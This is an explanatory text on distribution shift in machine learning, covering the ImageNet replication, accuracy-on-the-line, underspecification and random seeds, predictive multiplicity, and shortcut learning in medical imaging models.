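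In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The same newsletter text from a shop may be welcome in March and junk in June because its reader has lost interest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) works through artificial cases in which the inputs stay the same but some of the labels become random. A model that was perfect in training then makes mistakes that no model could avoid.

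Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. A new hospital may have older scanners, sicker patients and doctors who define a finding differently. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies one family of these combinations, in which covariate and label shift occur together, and notes that meaningful predictions about the new labels require some assumption about the kind of shift.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

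Even a deliberate attempt to keep conditions the same can fail. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them with almost the same instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories.

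Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, since the margin for 10,000 images is about one point at 95% confidence. The obvious suspect was years of tuning on the same test images. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. They gained slightly more:

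new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The order of the models also hardly changed, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. They showed how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images by building three versions of the test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its category. When the average selection frequency was 0.73, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test, and when it was 0.93, accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

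The version with the large drop was meant to match the original in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht's team had about ten workers rate each image, so each measured frequency depended partly on chance, and the Flickr pool contained many doubtful images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time in later flips. When 40 workers rated each image, selection frequency averaged 80.7% for the new photographs and 85.2% for the originals. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Photographs that fit several labels may explain some of the rest,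 according to work summarised by Anzaku (2024) in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*.

The correction makes the models look better, because most of the drop came from harder photographs. But it makes testing look less reliable, because a careful team following the procedure for an existing test unknowingly made the new version hard enough to lower accuracy by about eight points. A company that moves a model to another city usually has no such procedure to follow.

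### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNet results suggested that accuracy under shift might at least be predictable. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy under a shift, after stretching both scales so that the steps near 0% and 100% count for more. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, and R² measures how close (1 is a perfect fit):

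| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The replication by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
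| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise added | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing its size moved it along the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, but not off it. Where such a line exists, the model with the best ordinary test score is also likely to do best on the shifted data, though its accuracy there may be much lower.

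Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how a line could arise, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a model of skill s has accuracy

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a score on the stretched scale back into a percentage. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every model's score by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, a model at 97% falls to 92%, one at 90% falls to 78%, and one at 70% falls to 51%. The order stays the same and the better models lose less, much as in the real results.

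This account assumes that the same images are hard for every model. If models rely on different clues, a shift can lower the accuracy of some but not others. The clearest early exception was Camelyon17, in which models trained to detect tumours in patches of breast cancer tissue are tested on slides from a new hospital that stains and scans them differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Accuracy on the new hospital can also vary between training runs of the same model, but the differences between models remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each.

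### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found cases where ordinary accuracy was only weakly correlated with accuracy under shift, but none where higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) then reported such reversals on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues proved that a reversal can happen in a simple type of classifier when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. The model can then raise its ordinary score by using those features in ways that cause errors after the shift.

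The most serious challenge is that a line can result from averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to say whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across the whole fifth collection, ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of its images with the most negative correlation possible. They found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433 images, where the correlation was −0.60. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on these patients, especially those with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area.

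The researchers searched for a bad subset, which raises the question of whether they would have found one in any data. They used separate groups of models for the search and the final check, so the pattern isn't an accident of particular models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, so finding a negative one required a search. The search's success also varied widely, with the largest subset that had a clearly negative correlation making up about half of the shifted test set for toxic online comments but only 6% for object recognition in sketches.

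Despite this finding, the line is still useful to a hospital that treats the full mix of patients, which would do better on average with the higher-scoring model. But because the line describes the average, a hospital that specialises in lung disease might choose the worse model for its own patients by following it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting requires its ordinary accuracy and the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and that finding the slope and intercept normally takes labelled examples from that setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. On many shifts where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line, so a team can use agreement to estimate accuracy.

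Another method reweights the old test results to match the mix of images in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and 80% of the test images were taken in daytime. Its measured error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If half of the images in use were taken at night, which anyone can see without labelling pedestrians, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this importance weighting and points out that it assumes pure covariate shift. In the example, it also assumes that the new night images are like the old ones. If the detector is used in a city with darker streets, the true error rate could be much higher than 11%, and the estimate would not change.

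No amount of unlabelled data removes this difficulty. Two hospitals could produce identical sets of scans but define a disease differently. Any label-free method would then estimate the same accuracy for both, though the model's true accuracy would differ. In practice, the estimates are often useful and sometimes badly wrong. *ALSA* (2025) introduces a method whose average error stayed below 10 points on every dataset tried, while each rival method exceeded 10 points on at least one dataset. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, includes a case in which the models with higher estimated accuracy had lower true accuracy.

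It is safer to label some cases from the new setting and measure accuracy on those. If 1,000 cases are chosen at random, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3% by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Labelling 1,000 scans takes up some of a hospital's doctors' time, and the result holds only until the hospital's scanners, patients or definitions change again.

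## Why do equally accurate models behave differently in new conditions?

Retraining the same model could change its accuracy at the new hospital in the Camelyon17 tumour test. This can happen because the examples and the training method together often allow several good models, and chance determines which one a training run produces.

### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side in a room. A system learns to predict the room's temperature y from their readings x₁ and x₂, using the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data, both thermometers always show the true temperature, so the prediction equals (w₁ + w₂)y. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give perfect predictions, both on the training data and on held-out data from the same room.

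Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. The starting weights therefore decide which pair comes out. Now someone moves the second thermometer into the sun, where it reads 30 while the room is still at 20:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction when both read 20 | Prediction when they read 20 and 30 |
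|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.7 | 1 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| −0.7 and 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 and −2 | 2 and −1 | 20 | 10 |

When the weights add up to 1, the prediction is x₁ + w₂(x₂ − x₁), so the models' predictions differ in proportion to the gap between the readings. More training data from the same room would not reduce this disagreement, because the gap is zero in every example.

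Real data are full of near-duplicates like these. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), the founding study of the problem, gives an example from genetics. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so one variant can stand in for others in its cluster. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from 129 clusters, using one variant from each cluster and varying which ones they chose. The models were about equally accurate on British people kept out of training, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other ancestry. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

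### What underspecification means

The risk of a model f is its expected loss over the training distribution P, written R_P(f). The near-best models form a set:

F* = {f : R_P(f) ≤ lowest possible risk + ε}

where ε is a small tolerance. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. A good held-out score indicates that the returned model belongs to F*, but not which member it is. If the members behave differently in new conditions, arbitrary details of training determine how the system will behave there.

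D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. The number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where S is the number of people still susceptible in a population of N. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 1.25 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 a day. In a population of a million, the first pair predicts a peak of about 21,000 people infected at once, and the second about 535,000.

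The researchers fitted the model to early data they had simulated from the same equations, so the equations could not be wrong. The forecast still depended on the starting value of D in the fitting.

### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues retrained several systems of the kind that companies deploy, in most cases changing only the seed. They checked that the retrained models scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the application needs but an ordinary test doesn't measure.

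For image recognition they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of photographs. These 30 differed in their seeds and in how the researchers drew some of the starting weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
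|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. It varied much less on ObjectNet, whose images are real photographs, so the size of the variation depends heavily on the kind of change. But even copies with similar average accuracy can give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

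The medical results are less clear. Researchers tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. In a similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions, accuracy varied between copies within some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

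The clearest medical example is a model trained on the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test that hospitals usually do in the early morning. A test at another time often means that staff are already watching the patient closely, so a model can learn from the timing as well as the result. To test how much models relied on timing, the researchers altered the records to make early-morning entries look like afternoon ones, and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant. They compared two models that differed only in their random seed. The changes removed 1,400 of one model's alarms and 1,206 of the other's, but only 423 of these were common to both. They also added 394 new alarms for the first model and 764 for the second, with 103 common to both.

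Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found an even larger gap between ordinary and new conditions in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned the same system six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The share of words it got wrong varied between runs by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the best audiobook score was the worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so the order of the training examples was probably the main cause. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced, but did not eliminate, the random seed's influence on how evenly the system served different groups of speakers. Going through the original 460 hours three times instead of once increased that influence.

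### Failures that every run shares

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified failures from structural ones. In a structural failure, the model with the best score on the training distribution has to rely on a pattern that will not hold in use. Suppose the first thermometer was slightly faulty during training and the second was accurate. The best model would depend on the second, and every good run would fail when someone moved that thermometer into the sun. In one real case, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink may have reflected information that wasn't in the picture, in which case ignoring it would have reduced accuracy on the training distribution.

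In an underspecified failure, some equally accurate models would have worked in the new conditions, so a team can in principle add a requirement that selects them without losing any accuracy. A structural failure requires different data or a different training target, and the team may have to accept a lower score on the old test.

Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two apart, since a failure that varies from run to run is not purely structural. But a failure that appears in every run is not necessarily structural. If every run in the thermometer example started with both weights at zero, every run would predict 25 after the move, and retraining would show no variation, even though a model that predicts 20 fits the training data equally well. Similarly, in the image results, pixelation lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from each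 other. Some of that shared loss may come from tendencies built into the network and its training method, which changing the seed does not remove. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the problem for this reason.

Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, search for different models directly by adding a penalty to the loss that discourages a new model from relying on the same inputs as earlier ones. They tried this on a network that classifies breast cancers from gene activity. In ten ordinary training runs, nine genes were among the 25 most heavily weighted every time. The search then produced three models whose top 25 genes did not overlap. Their test accuracies were 82%, 78% and 81%, within the range of the ordinary runs, although the third did badly on another part of the loss, which rewards using few genes. A biologist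 who looked only at the ordinary runs might have concluded that those nine genes were essential to the prediction.

### The same person, different decisions

Equally accurate models can also disagree when conditions haven't changed. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trace this idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 named it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within ε of the best one. It is much like F*, except that the error is usually measured on a particular dataset. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set give different predictions for the same person.

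Equally accurate models can still disagree about many people. Two yes-or-no models that each misclassify 30% of people can disagree on as many as 60%, if they never misclassify the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measured this disagreement using American data on whether defendants reoffend. One model with an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's gave 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best one. On a related dataset about violent crime, the share with conflicting predictions was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people.

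Models that make the same yes-or-no decision in every case can still assign different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) includes an artificial example in which one such model gives a case a 9.3% risk and another gives it 40.0%. That difference would matter to a doctor or judge who looks at the number. A person refused a loan might also reasonably object if they learned that an equally accurate model would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier researchers who call this a "crisis of justifiability".

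Singh and Castillo's own results are more reassuring. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built 78 simple scoring models as possible replacements. If each model was wrong about 35% of the time, as similar models in the study were, their mathematical bound would guarantee only about 54% agreement between two models picked at random. The actual agreement was 91%, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, although they gave quite different weights to the same facts. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff between the two predictions. One possible reason for the high agreement is that Singh and Castillo allowed only models in which rehabilitation lowers the risk score and error rates are similar across groups, which ruled out many alternatives. Teams therefore need to measure how much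 equally good models disagree in each application. This may not require many models. In the experiments of *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set gave nearly the same estimates as about two million models.

### Comparing one lucky run with another

Seeds also affect claims that a new method is better than an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published measurements from medical imaging. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, on scales where 1 is perfect, and the researchers used 0.01 in their simulations. For image segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour, they add this variation to the usual uncertainty about the difference between methods A and B:

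total variance = variance from the test sample + δ_A² + δ_B²

A larger test set reduces only the first term. If δ is 0.01 for both methods, the standard deviation of the difference cannot fall below about 0.014. Even with unlimited test images, a method that leads by 0.01 would have a 24% chance of being no better on average across seeds. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead usually needs to exceed about 0.03 for anyone to be confident in it.

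Their estimates come from datasets with at most a few hundred test patients, and they expect less variation on larger datasets. The estimates also concern overall scores on a single test, so they do not show how differently models with equal scores would behave at a new hospital.

### Averaging several models

The simplest remedy is to train several models and average their predictions, which makes the result depend less on chance. In measurements that Sanchez and colleagues collected, using several models reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.017 to 0.006 for outlining the prostate, and from 0.024 to 0.005 for one way of assessing lymph nodes.

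But a stable prediction can still be wrong. Averaging the first three thermometer models always gives 25, even though one of them correctly predicts 20. With real networks, D'Amour and colleagues found that averaging helped on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on pixelated ones the average of all 50 copies never beat the best single copy.

A group of models can also provide a warning when their predictions differ. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, build groups for this purpose from equally accurate models that rely on different inputs, and treat a nearly even vote as a sign that the new case may be unlike the training data. Their groups also predicted better than other methods when there were many good models to choose from. In the thermometer example, the models' predictions would differ as soon as the two readings did. The warning fails when all the models make the same mistake,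 as they do in a structural failure.

Averaging has another drawback for decisions about people, because a score that comes from many models is harder to explain. Singh and Castillo instead give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with a typical single model of the same kind, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Whether to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt in this way is partly a legal and moral choice.

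### Adding what people already know

Another remedy is to rule out models that contradict outside knowledge. Epidemiologists do this when they take D from studies of infected patients instead of estimating it from case counts.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of adding clinical knowledge to a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. The unconstrained model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, with everything else equal, even after training on 68,345 patients. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They then trained a second model constrained to follow these rules. Both models had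 an AUC of 0.77, meaning that each would rank a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model did better. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge made performance worse, so the data were not compatible with every possible rule.

This supports D'Amour and colleagues' prediction that an underspecified model can be fixed without lowering its test score. But Vallon and colleagues tested both models on patients from the same database, so the experiment doesn't show that the constrained model would do better elsewhere.

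The method also works only if people can state the rule. Clinicians can say that a higher tumour stage should not improve survival, but nobody can write a similar rule about the pixels of a pedestrian. A constraint may also fail to remove its target. When D'Amour and colleagues trained the kidney model without the time of day, it scored as well as before. But they could still predict the time of day from the model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records contained the same information.

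### Choosing the model that passes

A team can also train many models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works for the condition tested but may not help with others. D'Amour and colleagues often found little correlation between equally accurate models' scores on different stress tests, so the model that does best on pixelated photographs might be only average when the contrast changes. Selection also cannot help if every candidate fails the test. And the team can only test for conditions that someone has thought of.

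The model that does best on a test may lose its advantage when the test is repeated with new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models trained with different random seeds by the share of images for which a verifier can prove that small pixel changes won't change the predicted label. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one set of images also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For a dataset of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so the best seed on the first set could easily be average on the second.

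## What do systems trained on one task learn to rely on?

Part of what a model relies on varies by chance between training runs, but some mistakes turn up in almost every run. For example, photo classifiers often recognise a cow by the grass around it and fail when the cow is on a beach. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training distribution but not on the intended task.

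### A scanner mark and a real sign

Suppose a hospital trains a system to detect a disease from X-rays, and half of its patients have the disease. One scanner, which staff use mostly for very ill patients, prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The presence or absence of this mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The real sign of the disease, a faint shadow in the lung, matches it in 80%. Each label records only whether the patient has the disease, so using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, even if the feature isn't a sign of the disease.

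The system then moves to a hospital where the mark appears at random:

| What the model uses | Accuracy at home | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mark | 95% | 50% |
| Only the shadow | 80% | 80% |
| Both, in the best combination for home | 95% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the errors of the mark and the shadow are independent. The mark then changes the odds of disease by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the shadow by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because the mark's factor is larger, the best model for the home hospital follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same yes-or-no answers as the mark alone. This makes the failure structural, in the sense of the previous section. The model's confidence is also misleading at the new hospital. When the mark and the shadow disagree, the model assigns a probability of 83% to the mark's answer, which is right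 only 20% of the time there.

Training also picks up the mark faster than the shadow. Suppose the model is a logistic regression like the spam filter, with features coded as +1 or −1 and all weights starting at zero. The average first push on a weight, (y − p) × feature, is 0.45 for the mark and 0.30 for the shadow. If the mark's weight reaches the value that fits its 95% reliability while the shadow's is still zero, the push on the shadow's weight falls to 0.057, because the mark already predicts most of the labels and leaves few errors for the shadow to correct. This small model would still give the shadow its proper weight eventually. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says that the usual classification loss encourages large networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

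### Why easy features win

The mark was the better predictor at home, but an easy feature can also win when a harder one predicts just as well. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, demonstrated it with two formulas, 1.5x⁵ + 2x and 1.5x⁴ + 2x. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the formulas never differ by more than about 0.12, but at x = 2 the first gives 52 and the second 28. The researchers trained a small network on 1,000 slightly noisy points from the first formula, all with x between 0 and 1. They gave the network x and one extra input, then tested it between 1 and 2:

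| Extra input | Typical error against the true formula | Typical error against the other formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| x⁴ | 9.1 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.1 |

All three networks fitted the training region equally well. The extra input added no information, since x determines x⁴. It only made one formula easier to build, and the network that received x⁴ learned the wrong formula almost exactly. Wen and colleagues attribute this to early training, when networks are close to linear functions of their inputs. They prove a version of the claim for an idealised kind of network.

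This is closely related to the preference for simple functions in Mingard and colleagues' seven-bit networks, which do better than chance because of it. That preference helps when the simplest rule that fits the data is the right one and hurts when that rule is a shortcut.

Engineers often train a self-driving model to imitate a person's actions from recent camera images. People drive smoothly, so the next action is nearly always the same as the last one, and a model can score well by repeating the last action. Wen and colleagues describe models that scored better on recorded driving when they could see past images, but failed on the road. Once such a car stops at a red light, it may stay there after the light turns green.

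### Four levels of solution

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned the location instead of the shape. The researchers sort the possible rules into four levels, each a smaller set inside the one before:

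| Level | Example for stars and moons | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Pictures with new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fits the training data | Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Also passes the held-out test | Use the location | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended solution | Use the shape | Works | Works | Works |

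Ordinary testing catches rules that fail at the first two levels, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. A system that counted white pixels would also pass the held-out test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Only pictures with varied sizes would reveal the shortcut.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule is easiest to learn depends on the network's structure, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image. Geirhos and colleagues also write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", but this is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how easy a solution is for a given network.

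### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

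A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the combined score apparently came from telling the two sources apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other images, so ranking all its patients above all the NIH patients, without looking at any image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

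Another network identified the correct hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so hiding the token would not have prevented the network from identifying it.

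To test whether differences in how common pneumonia was caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each source and the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but they split the cases differently:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
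| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated those scores. The evidence that it made the model worse at other hospitals is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the margins of error for its scores overlap.

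A model trained only on one hospital's patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell images taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards, without error on the test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model trained to detect it could use where an image was taken as a cue.

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams collected X-rays of infected patients from one place and X-rays of other people from another, so any consistent difference between the two sources also predicted the diagnosis. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers took their non-COVID images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

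DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 images from the NIH. The second used sources from a single Spanish region. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70.

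The researchers then edited images to find out what the models were using. In one pair, when they swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient, the estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate.

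DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss of accuracy at new hospitals. Simpler models lost just as much, and so did models tested only on cases that a radiologist could see in the image. The models probably used some real signs of disease, since the image regions that mattered most to their predictions sometimes included the lungs. But the researchers concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the performance.

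Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for shortcuts based on image sharpness and contrast. The search found them in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcut, which the search didn't cover.

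### Ink around a mole

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma-detection model on 130 moles, each photographed with and without violet surgical ink. Any change in the model's answer therefore had to come from the ink or the retaken photograph. The model was already approved for sale in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. Of the 107 harmless moles, it wrongly flagged 17 as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, it flagged only 3. It caught all 23 melanomas in the marked and cropped pictures and missed one in the unmarked pictures.

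The likely cause is that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, though the experiment did not examine those images. The ink led to false alarms, but missing a melanoma could be more dangerous. *Ensuring medical AI safety* notes that plasters in skin photographs appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a mole is harmless.

### Do current medical models still do this?

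Many recent medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. Developers then add a small classifier for each task. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in the foundation model can pass into every system built on it.

Differences between hospitals still have a strong effect on these models. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 small images of tissue from five kinds of cancer and five centres. For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

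robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer ÷ neighbours from the same centre

An index well above 1 would mean that biology matters more than the centre the data came from. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its output identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer with only 83%.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that information about the hospital can be present without affecting the diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues tested a classifier that labels each image according to its nearest neighbours. When it used Phikon-v2 and named the wrong cancer, the closest neighbour with that wrong label came from the patient's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with about 20% if the hospital had no influence. So the hospital did affect the answers in this case.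 However, this kind of classifier cannot learn to ignore the hospital, while other kinds might.

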